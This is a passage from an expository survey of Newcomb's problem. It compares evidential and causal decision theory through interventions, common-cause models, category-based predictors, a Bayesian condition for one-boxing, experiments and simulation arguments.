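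The agent can't hold both the predictor's accuracy and the probability of the forecast fixed, and the joint distribution doesn't determine which one to hold fixed, because it only describes her credences before the change. The story seems to support either choice. The predictor is almost always right, which suggests holding the accuracy fixed, but the box is already full or empty, which suggests holding the probability of the forecast fixed.

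Other stories do make clear what stays fixed. *Newcomb's Paradox* (Johnson, 2025) quotes a 1982 example that Levi called the "pseudo Newcomb problem". Someone draws one opaque box at random from each of two urns. In one urn, 10 of the 100 boxes contain $1,000,000, and in the other, 90 of the 100 do. The agent can take either the box from the poorer urn and a transparent box containing $1,000, or just the box from the richer urn. The urns fix the probability of the million given each choice, as in Fearful's game, so she should take the single box.

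In an example of Realist's game, a lottery decides whether the opaque box is full, and nobody tries to predict anything. The agent should obviously take both boxes.

EDT and CDT recommend the same choice in each of these stories. They recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem because it combines a forecast correlated with the choice and a box whose contents the choice can't affect. Wolpert and Benford argue that people who find this combination paradoxical are trying to play two games at once.

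## Does a conditional-independence model settle the choice?

Wolpert and Benford gave a sound proof that nobody can play both Fearful's game and Realist's game, except in a trivial case. Their broader conclusion, that Bayesian decision theory gives one best choice as soon as someone specifies a single set of conditional independencies, is doubtful.

### Arrows and accuracy

Fearful and Realist have arrows in opposite directions, but both factorisations fit the same joint distribution, so the probabilities are the same. With an accuracy of 0.9, a follower of EDT who draws Realist's arrow still values one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000.

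Realist reaches a different answer only because he then deletes his arrow, which makes the choice and the forecast independent. Neal objects that this removes the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of Newcomb's problem. Without that skill, evidentialists and causalists would agree on taking both boxes.

Neal is right about the story, and his objection also casts doubt on whether Realist accurately describes two-boxers. Lewis, for example, accepted that the predictor is reliable and still favored taking both boxes. Wolpert and Benford could answer that such people accept the predictor's skill at the start and then reason as if it had none, but that criticism is fair only if two-boxing requires the choice and the forecast to be probabilistically independent.

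Li and Zenker assume that a conditional-independence model settles the choice when they infer probabilistic independence from causal independence in their third step. A follower of CDT need not make this inference, since causally independent things can be correlated, as a barometer's needle and the rain are.

The needle and the rain have a common cause, but Stern shows in *The Chances of Choices* that credences can be correlated without one. Suppose two meteorologists forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai. One puts the chance of each at 0.8 and the other at 0.4, and both treat the two events as independent. A woman in New Orleans knows that one of them has the chances right but has no idea which, so her credence in bad air is 0.6. Then she sees rain. The forecaster who said 0.8 is now twice as likely to be right as the other, so her credence in bad air should rise to 0.67.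 She is certain throughout that neither event affects the other and that they have no common cause.

So a two-boxer can consistently say that her choice doesn't influence the forecast but is excellent evidence about it. Li and Zenker's contradiction arises only for those who also think that an agent should treat her own acts as probabilistically independent of whatever they don't influence. Some causalists think this because of their views about what choosing is.

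### A disposition that causes both

Neither game includes the usual explanation of the predictor's success, which is that something about the agent influences both the forecast and the choice. In the blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz calls this explanation the obvious hypothesis and takes the common cause to be the agent's disposition to one-box or two-box.

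Suppose that half of all participants are disposed to one-box and half to two-box. The forecast matches the disposition with probability 0.95. The choice also matches it with probability 0.95, and the two kinds of mismatch are unrelated. A group of 800 participants then looks like this:

| Disposition | Full box, takes one | Full box, takes both | Empty box, takes one | Empty box, takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
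| To one-box | 361 | 19 | 19 | 1 |
| To two-box | 1 | 19 | 19 | 361 |
| Total | 362 | 38 | 38 | 362 |

The disposition screens off the choice from the forecast. Among the 400 people disposed to one-box, the box is full for 361 of the 380 who take one box and 19 of the 20 who take both, or 95 per cent in each case. In the whole group, however, the box is full for 362 of the 400 who take one box and 38 of the 400 who take both. The predictor is therefore right 90.5 per cent of the time for each choice.

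An agent who doesn't know her own disposition can use these proportions as her credences. If she conditions on her choice, as EDT requires, the values are:

One-boxing: 0.905 × 1,000,000 + 0.095 × 0 = 905,000

Two-boxing: 0.095 × 1,001,000 + 0.905 × 1,000 = 96,000

### Intervening on the choice

A medical trial shows why someone might want a different calculation. Suppose people who take a supplement get a disease less often, but only because they also tend to exercise more. Taking the supplement is then a sign of good health. If researchers decide who takes it, taking it is no longer such a sign, because the people they choose are no more likely to exercise than anyone else. In the terms of a causal graph, the researchers have intervened on the variable "takes the supplement".

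Pearl turned this idea into a procedure, sometimes called graph surgery. Applied to the choice of one box, it has four steps:

1. Write the joint probability as the causal graph factorises it: P(disposition) × P(forecast given disposition) × P(choice given disposition).
2. Delete the arrow from disposition to choice, and with it the factor P(choice given disposition).
3. Set the choice to one-boxing and leave the other factors as they were.
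4. Work out the probability of a full box from the remaining factors: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5.

The procedure gives the same probability of a full box for two-boxing, so the values are:

One-boxing: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

Two-boxing: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

If an experimenter made all 800 participants take one box, 400 of them would find it full and the average winnings would be $500,000. If the experimenter made them all take both, the same 400 boxes would be full and the average would be $501,000.

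The two calculations differ only in how they treat the disposition. Conditioning on one-boxing raises the probability of a one-boxing disposition from 0.5 to 0.95, whereas intervening on the choice leaves it at 0.5.

One model with one set of conditional independencies thus supports two answers. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses this contrast to define EDT and CDT within a single structural model. The expected payoffs also match those from the two games. Fearful gets 905,000 for one-boxing and 96,000 for two-boxing if the accuracy is 0.905, while Realist gets 500,000 and 501,000 if the probability of a one-boxing forecast is 0.5. Fearful and Realist may therefore agree completely about the situation but disagree about how to use the model.

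A follower of CDT also needs to know which way the arrows point, and the conditional independencies don't always determine this. In another version of the story, the agent chooses first. Her choice leaves a trace in her brain that matches it 95 per cent of the time, and a scanner reads the trace with the same reliability and fills the box accordingly. The graph is now a chain from choice to trace to forecast. If half the participants take one box, the joint distribution and the conditional independencies are the same as before, with the trace in place of the disposition. But no arrow points to the choice, so surgery removes nothing, and intervening on the choice gives an expected payoff of 905,000 for one-boxing and 96,000 for two-boxing. CDT recommends two boxes in the first story and one in the second, so for its followers the conditional independencies don't always determine a best choice.

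### Is choosing an intervention?

Glymour and Meek argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the debate between EDT and CDT is misplaced. They think both sides can use Jeffrey's formula, but that the two sides disagree about what happens when a person decides. The causalist thinks deciding is an intervention, so she conditions on an action that brings about her taking one box. The evidentialist thinks it isn't, so she conditions on taking one box itself. According to Stern's *Decision and Intervention* (2019), Glymour and Meek don't say whether an agent should regard her own decisions as interventions.

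This proposal would turn the disagreement into one about facts, but only if the agent can condition on an intervention. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, reports Christopher Hitchcock's objection that do(A), Pearl's notation for an intervention, isn't an event in the original probability space. Stern adds that Glymour and Meek's set-up gives every intervention a probability of zero, and that conditioning on such events departs from Jeffrey's theory. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, defends the opposite view, that we can regard the probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. If Hitchcock is right, EDT and CDT have different rules after all.

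Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues for removing the arrows into an act. An agent forms an intention from her beliefs and desires. She may then believe that she will act on it, but this belief plays no part in forming the intention, so a model of her decision should leave it out. The model therefore contains no probabilities for her acts, and it has no arrows into them because such arrows would require those probabilities. Spohn reads Pearl the same way, with the agent starting as an outside observer and then gaining the power to set some of the variables.

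In Spohn's model, anything causally independent of an act is also probabilistically independent of it, as Li and Zenker's third step requires. But this doesn't restore their contradiction, because the predictor's accuracy holds in the distribution before the surgery, while the independence holds in the distribution after it. They conflict only if someone assumes that both hold in the same distribution.

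An evidentialist will reply that Spohn has excluded the predictor's record from the agent's deliberation, when the record's relevance is the point in dispute. Spohn later came to think that this model is incomplete, because an agent can also reflect on what causes her acts. He now argues that causalists should take one box.

Stern's *The Chances of Choices* sets out another argument for interventionist two-boxing. A participant should be confident that she is not intervening, since the predictor is good at forecasting people like her and she has no reason to consider herself an exception. But the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention. She should therefore ignore the possibilities in which she isn't intervening and choose as if she were. This is a strange position for someone who cares only about money, because she bases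 her decision on an assumption she thinks is almost certainly false. Joyce's advice to set determinism aside had the same drawback.

### Against treating choices as interventions

Schwarz objects that the agent's situation may contain nothing that could count as an intervention. In a causal model, an intervention requires a cause of the choice that is independent of the other causes in the model. Suppose that the disposition fully determines the choice and that all the errors are the predictor's, who reads the disposition correctly 90.5 per cent of the time. The correlation is the same as before, and anyone can still do the surgery on paper, but the choice now has no independent cause. Schwarz doesn't think that this deprives the agent of a real choice, since robots presumably lack free will that escapes causal determination and still have decisions to make.

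Even if an independent cause of the choice exists, it may be outside the agent's control. In the model with 800 participants, 5 per cent of choices go against the disposition. Random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles could cause these choices, though an interventionist might like to attribute them to her will. The fluctuations would count as interventions in the technical sense, but she has no control over them, and it would be wrong to evaluate her options by conditioning on them.

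Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, argues that only some participants can intervene. If the predictor is right in every possible case, not just in every case so far, nothing could make the choice differ from the forecast, so an intervention is impossible. An intervention is also impossible if the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are pure chance, with no hidden cause. Stern thinks EDT gives the correct advice in both cases. In the second, EDT's expected value is 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing.

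His example of a person who can intervene is Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so the two are correlated. But her decision to have yellowish skin has nothing to do with her iron levels, so she would be foolish to worry that it makes fatigue more likely.

A participant may also be unsure whether she is intervening. Stern considers a rule that averages the two kinds of expected utility, weighted by her credences that she is and isn't intervening. Suppose one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000 if she is intervening, while one-boxing is worth 905,000 and two-boxing 96,000 if she isn't. One-boxing then has the higher average unless she is more than 99.88 per cent confident that she is intervening. Under this rule, as under Kment's mixed theory, almost everyone would take one box.

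The meteorologists pose a different problem. An agent who is unsure of the chances can have credences that correlate her intervention with an outcome, even when she is sure the two are unconnected. Schwarz gives an example with two equally credible hypotheses. On one, the intervention and the outcome each have a chance of 0.9, and on the other, each has a chance of 0.1. Her credence in the outcome is 0.5, but 0.82 given that she intervenes. If she conditions on the intervention, she relies on the kind of correlation that causalists tell her to ignore.

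In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern looks for a conception of choice that would remove such correlations. One proposal is that a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. Another is that the agent must be certain of the chances, whatever they are. On either proposal, if she regards her choice as genuine, each option's chance is the same under every hypothesis she takes seriously, so her choice can't be evidence for one hypothesis over another.

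The requirement of equal chances is much stronger, and Stern prefers it for one type of case. A pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better when the cause is smoking than when it is a genetic condition. Given the oracle's prediction, taking up smoking would be good news, even as an intervention, because it would offer another explanation for the low weight. But smoking wouldn't change the baby's genes, so according to CDT she shouldn't smoke if she would dislike it. Stern thinks that requiring equal chances can give this verdict and that requiring known chances can't, but he doesn't commit to either requirement. Few real choices would meet the requirement of equal chances, because upbringing and character make most people more likely to choose some options than others.

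Lewis's formula is a simpler way to reach the causalist's answer, and it lets an agent treat her choice as an ordinary event with causes. In his post, Schwarz concludes that causal models are useful for spelling out Lewis's dependency hypotheses, but that decision theory can do without interventions. He later wrote that Stern had persuaded him that things were "not so easy". Still, in Newcomb's problem, at least, a two-boxer doesn't have to believe that her choice is uncaused.

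### Who controls which distribution

Wolpert and Benford can answer the objection about arrows because their games also specify what each player can set. The games would therefore differ even if they had the same joint distribution.

They could say something similar about the common-cause model. It gives the probabilities of disposition, forecast and choice, but not which of these three the agent controls. Once we specify whether the predictor's accuracy or the probability of a full box stays fixed when she changes her mind, there is one best choice. On this view, two answers from one model would only show that the model was incomplete.

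This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original claim. A list of conditional independencies no longer determines the best choice without an added statement of control. That statement sounds causal because it is about what would stay the same if the agent acted differently.

Although Wolpert and Benford claim to do without causation, they also explain the two games in causal terms. In Fearful's game the choice influences the forecast. To represent this in ordinary game theory, the predictor would have to move after seeing the choice, which they acknowledge contradicts Newcomb's story. In Realist's game the choice and the forecast are causally independent, which fits the story. On a causal reading, then, Fearful's game has the order of events wrong and Realist's leaves out the predictor's skill, while the common-cause model represents both correctly.

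Wolpert and Benford can stipulate what each player controls in their games without a theory of causation, just as the rules of chess list each player's available moves without one. This is enough for their proof of incompatibility. But a participant in Newcomb's problem has no such rules to specify which distribution she controls. She has to work this out from the story, most obviously from what she can influence in it. The box is already full or empty, and she can't change that.

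An evidentialist can accept these causal facts and still hold the predictor's accuracy fixed when comparing her options, because she cares about what each act indicates. But then specifying the game amounts to choosing between EDT and CDT, and Wolpert and Benford's analysis gives her no reason to prefer either.

### When the agent is certain of her choice

The incompatibility proof has an exception for an agent who is certain what she will do, and Wolpert and Benford advise her to be certain of one-boxing. This advice assumes that she can choose what to be certain of and that the forecast will match, as in Fearful's game.

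In the common-cause model, no agent starts out certain of what she will choose, since even one who knows that she is disposed to two-box has a 5 per cent chance of taking one box. An agent can become certain by making up her mind and treating her decision as evidence. Her credence that the opaque box is full then falls to 0.095 if she decides on two boxes and rises to 0.905 if she decides on one. CDT favours two-boxing in both cases because its ranking doesn't depend on that credence.

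EDT has more trouble here, because one-boxing has no evidential expected utility, on the usual definition, for an agent who is certain to take both boxes. The predictor's accuracy doesn't help, since Wolpert and Benford define it only for choices with a probability above zero. An evidentialist could keep the figure of 0.905 for one-boxing by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. But that figure would be an extra assumption, because the agent's joint distribution has only zeros in the row for one-boxing.

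## What can a participant rationally believe about the predictor?

EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem only if the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box. In a 2018 collection, José Luis Bermúdez doubts that a rational agent's choice could be such evidence in a realistic case. According to Gallow's review of the collection, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Bermúdez's reason is that such an agent can get all the readily available information about the forecast before she decides. Her choice is then no further evidence about the box, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

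Gallow notes that this is close to Eells's tickle defence, though Eells was defending EDT and Bermúdez is questioning whether Newcomb problems ever arise. Bermúdez accepts that people face the choices usually given as examples of Newcomb problems. A voter may take her own vote as a sign that like-minded people are voting too, and a Calvinist may take his resistance to temptation as a sign that God has already chosen him for heaven. Bermúdez denies only that EDT and CDT differ on what these people should do.

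He ends with a challenge, which Neal quotes, to describe a decision problem in full and explain convincingly how a rational person in it could have the conditional probabilities that make the two theories conflict. One-boxers have had similar doubts. Ahmed calls Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face.

### Forecasts from categories

Neal answers the challenge by describing a predictor that has no special powers. It sorts people into categories, using facts such as birthplace, brain size and whether they have studied philosophy, and it knows how often people in each category take one box. Philosophy students probably differ from everyone else even in how much they like popcorn and how well they play backgammon, so it would be a surprising coincidence if both groups took one box at exactly the same rate.

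In one of his examples, 80 per cent of participants belong to a category in which 5 per cent take one box. The other 20 per cent belong to a category in which 55 per cent do. A group of 1,000 people then looks like this:

| | Take one box | Take both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large category | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Small category | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The predictor could simply forecast whatever most people in a category do, and so fill the box only for the small category. It would then be right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73 per cent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89 per cent). To make the two accuracies equal, it also fills the box for a random 13.9 per cent of the large category:

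One-boxers with a full box: 110 + 0.139 × 40 = 115.6 of 150, or 0.770

Two-boxers with an empty box: 0.861 × 760 = 654.4 of 850, or 0.770

With these two categories, the predictor can reach an accuracy of at most 0.770 for both groups at once. This is far above 0.5005, the accuracy at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing.

Finding out the one-boxing rates is difficult because people may answer a hypothetical question differently from how they would act with real money. Neal imagines a rich and unscrupulous predictor that begins with fake Newcomb problems, in which it shows people false evidence of a certain accuracy and observes their choices. If the one-boxing rates are too similar across categories to support that accuracy, it tries a lower figure on new people. Eventually the advertised accuracy should match one it can achieve, and it can then build up an honest record. The process might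 never settle on a figure above 0.5005, though Neal sees little reason to expect that.

### What the choice reveals

Suppose a participant knows everything in the table, and the predictor's rule, but not which category she is in. This would be odd if the categories depended on height, but not if they depended on a gene variant. Before choosing, she thinks it 20 per cent likely that she is in the small category. If she takes one box, that rises to 110/150, or 73 per cent. If she takes both, it falls to 90/850, or 11 per cent. The box is certainly full if she is in the small category, and has a 13.9 per cent chance of being full if she is in the large one, so:

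Chance of a full box if she takes one: 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

Chance of a full box if she takes both: 0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230

She should therefore expect the predictor to be right about her with probability 0.770, whichever choice she makes. Her choice is evidence about her category, and her category determines how likely the predictor was to fill the box. This is the kind of explanation Bermúdez asked for.

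Now suppose that she knows her category as well. The predictor used only the category and a random draw, so her choice tells her nothing more about the box. EDT assigns these values in the three situations:

| What she knows about her category | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 770,000 | 231,000 |
| She is in the large category | 139,000 | 140,000 |
| She is in the small category | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

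Bermúdez is right about this better-informed participant. Neal finds another like her in a story by Christopher Viger and colleagues, meant to make fun of two-boxers. A philosophy graduate student on a game show with an oracle called Cassandra takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. But Cassandra had asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student, and she could see that such students disapproved of one-boxing. She could therefore work out beforehand that the box was probably empty, so even by EDT she should have taken the $1,000.

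### The sure-thing principle

EDT's advice in the table is strange. The participant should take both boxes if she learns her category, whether it is the large one or the small one, but only one box if she doesn't learn it. Savage's businessman bought the property without waiting for the election result because he would have bought it either way. By the same reasoning, she should take both boxes without learning her category.

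The philosopher John Pollock used a similar argument in 2010. In his story, the predictor relies on a gene that comes in two variants, and a participant can take a test to find out which she has. Pollock considers it uncontroversial that she should take both boxes after either result. He concludes that she should take both without the test and shouldn't pay $500 for it. Neal agrees, provided that such tests are rare and come after the forecast. If many participants could take them, the tests would change the choices that the predictor bases its forecasts on.

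Ahmed replies, in a passage Neal quotes, that the participant faces a different problem once she gets the information. Her acts are symptoms of what is in the box only until then, so she can rationally choose differently afterwards. Insisting that only causal information should change her mind would "beg the question against EDT".

The figures support him on one point. Jeffrey and Pearl both limited the sure-thing principle to cases where the act doesn't change the probability of the event. Here the event is belonging to the small category, which has a probability of 73 per cent given one-boxing and 11 per cent given two-boxing. The principle doesn't apply if the limit concerns probabilistic dependence, but it does if the limit concerns causal influence, because taking one box doesn't change a person's genes. So the clash doesn't refute EDT without a further argument about which kind of independence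 matters, the same question over which Nozick's two principles conflict in the original problem.

However, Ahmed's reply implies that the participant would pay to avoid information. If she considers herself typical, learning her category and then taking both boxes is worth about $312,000 (0.8 × $140,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000), while staying ignorant and taking one box is worth $770,000. She would therefore pay over $450,000 not to learn her category, much as she would pay not to look inside the box.

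Her attitude reverses if she is already almost completely certain that she will take one box. Her credence that the box is full is then about 0.77, and finding out her category won't lower it on average but will lead her to take the extra $1,000. She would therefore pay Pollock's $500 for a test that leads her to take both boxes whatever it shows, when she could have taken them both without paying. An evidentialist can accept both results without contradiction, but neither seems like good advice.

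Neal suspects that stories about a single gene fail to persuade one-boxers because real causes would be much more complicated. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet, reading and perhaps bowling skill. A participant there knows that the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, but has no idea which of these differences it uses or how they affect her own thinking. He argues that two-boxing would be best if she knew the causes, whatever they were, so it is also best when she doesn't. This is the sure-thing argument with many more cases, and Ahmed's reply applies equally well.

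### Knowing one's category but not its habits

The participants considered so far know either too little about themselves to be realistic or so much that the problem disappears. A more natural participant knows her category and its size but has no idea how people in it choose. This kind of ignorance is common. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalls that when he first heard of the problem, he assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right 90 per cent of the time by predicting that everyone would.

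Neal works out what such a participant should believe if she knows that the predictor's accuracy is 0.7 and that it uses two categories:

1. She starts by treating every one-boxing rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, separately for each category.
2. She discards every pair of rates that would make an accuracy of 0.7 impossible. Most of the discarded pairs have similar rates in both categories.
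3. She treats her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, high rates in her category become more probable. If she takes both, low rates do.
4. For each remaining pair of rates, she works out how often the predictor must fill the box for people in her category, and she averages the results.

Her credence that the forecast is right comes out the same whether she takes one box or both:

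| Sizes of the categories | Participant in the first | Participant in the second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 per cent | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 80 and 20 per cent | 0.717 | 0.631 |

If the two categories are the same size, nothing distinguishes them, so knowing which one she is in doesn't help the participant. If they differ in size, the predictor's overall record depends mostly on the larger category, and a member of the smaller one has reason to trust it less. The two figures in the second row still average 0.7 when weighted by category size.

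These results depend on what the participant believes at the start. With one of the more lopsided sets of starting beliefs, a member of the 20 per cent category thinks the forecast is right with probability 0.769 if she takes one box but only 0.287 if she takes both. Neal wouldn't call this a proper Newcomb problem, because he requires a participant's confidence in the forecast to stay at or very near the advertised accuracy for either choice. But EDT and CDT still disagree about it, so his condition is stricter than necessary for the two theories to conflict. The box is full with probability 0.769 given one-boxing and 0.713 given two-boxing, so one-boxing has an evidential value of 769,000 and two-boxing 714,000.

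Real people also know things about themselves that no predictor has recorded. A participant might have had an unusual religious upbringing, or have just thought of what seems to her a brilliant new argument for two-boxing, and she might doubt that a predictor using broad categories could have allowed for that. Neal models this by adding a private trait that the predictor doesn't use. If half of all participants have the trait, and the predictor's categories are also equal in size, confidence in the forecast stays at 0.700. If only 20 per cent have it, the confidence of those who do should fall to 0.562, which is still high enough for EDT to recommend one box.

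He admits that nobody could guarantee this for real participants, given all their private knowledge. The predictor can help by keeping its categories secret. One fair objection is that the participant then faces a Newcomb problem only because someone has hidden information from her. But Bermúdez's argument was about readily available information, and people often have to decide without knowing things that others know about them.

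Schwarz describes a simpler set-up in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*. A man tells the participant that she has just swallowed a pill that stops her from forming memories for a few minutes. He says she also took it yesterday, before facing the same two boxes with the same information, and that he put $1,000 in the opaque box today only if she took that box alone yesterday. The transparent box holds $10, and all the money goes to her favourite charity. She has watched him do this successfully with other people, though they might be paid actors. Schwarz thinks many people in her position would be more than 80 per cent confident that he was telling the truth. In his view, that much confidence is enough, because a person who believes that someone has forecast her choice faces Newcomb's problem whether or not anyone has.

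Private knowledge is less of a worry here. Whatever is unusual about the participant's upbringing or way of reasoning was just as unusual yesterday, so her earlier self is a much better guide to her choice than a category of strangers would be.

### How much more the predictor must know

In all these cases, EDT recommends taking one box because the predictor has information about the participant's choice that she lacks. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) calculates how much of this information the predictor needs for EDT to recommend one box. Hoang's predictor is a Bayesian that started with the same credences as the participant and has all her evidence plus some of its own. It estimates the probability e that she will take one box, then tosses a biased coin to fill the opaque box with probability e.

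Let p be the participant's act credence in one-boxing before she has made up her mind. She doesn't know e, but she has credences about what it might be, and σ² is the variance of e according to those credences. The condition follows in five steps:

1. If she learned e, she would adopt it as her own act credence, since the predictor has all her evidence and more. Her present credence p must therefore be the average of the values she thinks e might have.
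2. For a given e, she takes one box with probability e, and the coin independently fills the box with probability e. The chance of both is e². Averaged over the possible values of e, this is p² + σ², because a variance is the average square minus the square of the average.
3. Dividing by p gives the chance of a full box if she takes one: p + σ²/p.
4. The overall chance of a full box is p, so the chance that it is full and she takes both is p − p² − σ². Dividing by 1 − p gives the chance of a full box if she takes both: p − σ²/(1 − p).
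5. The difference between these two chances is σ²/p + σ²/(1 − p), which simplifies to σ²/(p(1 − p)).

Taking one box costs her the small prize n and raises her chance of the large prize m by this difference. On EDT, it is therefore at least as good as taking both if and only if

σ²/(p(1 − p)) ≥ n/m

If we count one-boxing as 1 and two-boxing as 0, p(1 − p) is the variance of her choice, which measures her uncertainty about it. The left-hand side is thus the share of that uncertainty she expects the predictor's extra evidence to remove. It is 0 if she thinks the predictor knows no more than she does, and close to 1 if she thinks it is almost omniscient.

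The numbers here come from Neal's first example. Suppose the participant doesn't know her category, and the predictor now fills the box by coin toss, with a probability of 0.05 for the large category and 0.55 for the small one.

p = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.15

σ² = 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.15)² + 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.15)² = 0.04

σ²/(p(1 − p)) = 0.04/0.1275 = 0.31

The box is full with probability 0.417 if the participant takes one box and 0.103 if she takes both. The difference, 0.314, is more than 300 times the threshold of 0.001. The evidential values are about 417,000 for one-boxing and 104,000 for two-boxing, so EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin, although more than half of one-boxers get nothing.

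The condition also shows how little extra knowledge the predictor needs for one-boxing to be the right choice under EDT. Suppose that the participant is evenly divided between the two acts. If she thinks the predictor's estimate is equally likely to be 0.49 or 0.51, the ratio is 0.0004, and under EDT she should take both boxes. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 0.48 or 0.52, the ratio is 0.0016, and she should take one. So an evidentialist who relies on the tickle defence to justify taking both boxes must believe that the predictor knows almost nothing about her that she doesn't know herself.

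Hoang proves that an agent who is unsure of her own choices can't count on always making the one she prefers by this standard. Hoang also thinks it quite ordinary for outsiders to know more about an agent's choices than the agent does. A philosopher who has posed the problem to generations of students may be better at guessing a new student's answer than the student is, and large institutions hire outside auditors to find out how they make their own decisions.

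But his assumptions are strong. If the participant has all the predictor's evidence, she knows e, and given what she knows, the contents depend only on the coin. If the coin is unrelated to her choice, she should take both boxes. If each of them has evidence that the other lacks, as with the private traits in Neal's model, step 1 fails. Hoang expects that one-boxing would still be better in that case if the predictor were better informed, but he does not prove it.

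### An experiment with an imaginary program

*Thinking through uncertainty* describes a 1992 experiment in which Shafir and Tversky tried to put people in this position. After several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, they told each participant that a program developed at MIT had been analysing their answers throughout the session and had predicted their choice in one last problem. One box held 20 points, and the other held either 250 points or nothing. They also told participants that 92 per cent of those who had chosen only the second box had found 250 points in it, against 17 per cent of those who had chosen both. By these figures, the expected value under EDT was 230 points for taking only the second box and 62.5 for taking both. Of the 40 participants, 65 per cent took only the second box.

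Shafir and Tversky thought that the one-boxers had made a mistake, because a program that studies earlier answers gives nobody a reason to give up the 20 points. They compared this with their results from prisoner's dilemmas. Many people competed when they knew the other player's choice, whether that was to compete or to cooperate, but cooperated when they didn't know it. That violates the sure-thing principle. Shafir and Tversky attributed it to "quasi-magical" thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence something that they know it can't. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992) gives another explanation for such patterns. A person may have one reason for an act if an event happens and a different reason if it doesn't, but no clear reason while they don't know which is the case.

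But EDT recommends the same pattern to someone who takes her own choice as a sign of what the other player or the program has done. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the one-boxers were confused or were following their evidence.

It is also unclear whether the participants faced Newcomb's problem. Neal points out that the program didn't exist, the stakes were about a dollar, and the session took about 40 minutes, which left little time for thought. Participants may have accepted the stated accuracy because checking it wasn't worth the trouble. Ahmed suspects they thought the program had identified their initial inclinations. If so, anyone aware of her own inclination would have learned nothing more about the prediction from her choice, and under EDT she should have taken both boxes. Neal sees little sign that they thought this. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that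 would have identified 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers from their earlier answers. Since they chose the rule using the same 40 people, it would probably do worse with new ones, but it suggests that the program they invented was not absurd.

A later result raises a similar doubt about two-boxers. If someone who trusts the predictor takes both boxes and then forgets her choice, she should be pleased to learn that she took only one, because she would then probably be rich. Yet *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* found that the two-boxers it studied did not distinguish between what they would choose and what they would like to learn they had chosen. They may not have thought it through, or they may never have believed that the predictor's record applied to them, in which case taking both boxes would also be the right choice under EDT.

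### A predictor that simulates the participant

A predictor who only sorts people into categories can achieve limited accuracy, because a participant's decision might depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal argues that an accuracy such as 0.9999 would require the predictor to scan her brain and simulate her thoughts and the room around her in detail. This is far beyond present technology and may be impossible in principle, since quantum physics forbids copying a physical state perfectly. Lewis had already named simulation as the best way to predict someone, and Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others didn't see what follows from it.

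If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulated participant is conscious too. She has the same thoughts as the real participant and sees the same two boxes, so a person deliberating in front of the boxes can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. If she is real, the contents are already settled, and taking only one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor fills the real box.

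| | If she is real | If she is the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of taking one box instead of two | The real participant loses $1,000 | The real participant gains $1,000,000 |

With an even credence in each possibility, the difference in causal expected utility is

0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

So CDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing, EDT by a margin of 999,000 times the predictor's accuracy. CDT recommends it whenever the participant thinks there is more than about one chance in a thousand that she is the simulation, so she need not think she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant.

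The calculation assumes that a simulated participant, who will probably stop existing soon after she chooses, wants the real one to get the money. If she doesn't care, only the case in which she is real matters to her, and the old disagreement returns. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who can't rule out that she is the real participant.

If the predictor runs several imperfect simulations and follows the majority, a participant can earn more by leaving the choice partly to chance. With three simulations, the best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.9998, which earns an average of eight cents more than the million.

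One could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the participant isn't sure that the prediction comes before her choice. Neal accepts that reading as possible, but concludes that Newcomb's problem then can't have a nearly perfect predictor, since he thinks only simulation could make predictions that accurate. On either reading, the strong appeal of one-boxing when the predictor is almost never wrong would not support EDT over CDT.

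This depends on his claim that only simulation could be so accurate, which the memory-blocking pill casts some doubt on. A person with the same information two days running might repeat her choice very reliably, with no computer involved. Yet the pill creates the same kind of uncertainty, because if the man told her the same story yesterday, it may have been false then, and she can't be sure that today isn't the first day. If it is, her choice will determine what he puts in tomorrow's box. With $10 in one box and $1,000 at stake in the other, CDT recommends taking one box if her credence that this is the first day exceeds 1 per cent.

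## Is there always one best choice when a predictor responds to it?

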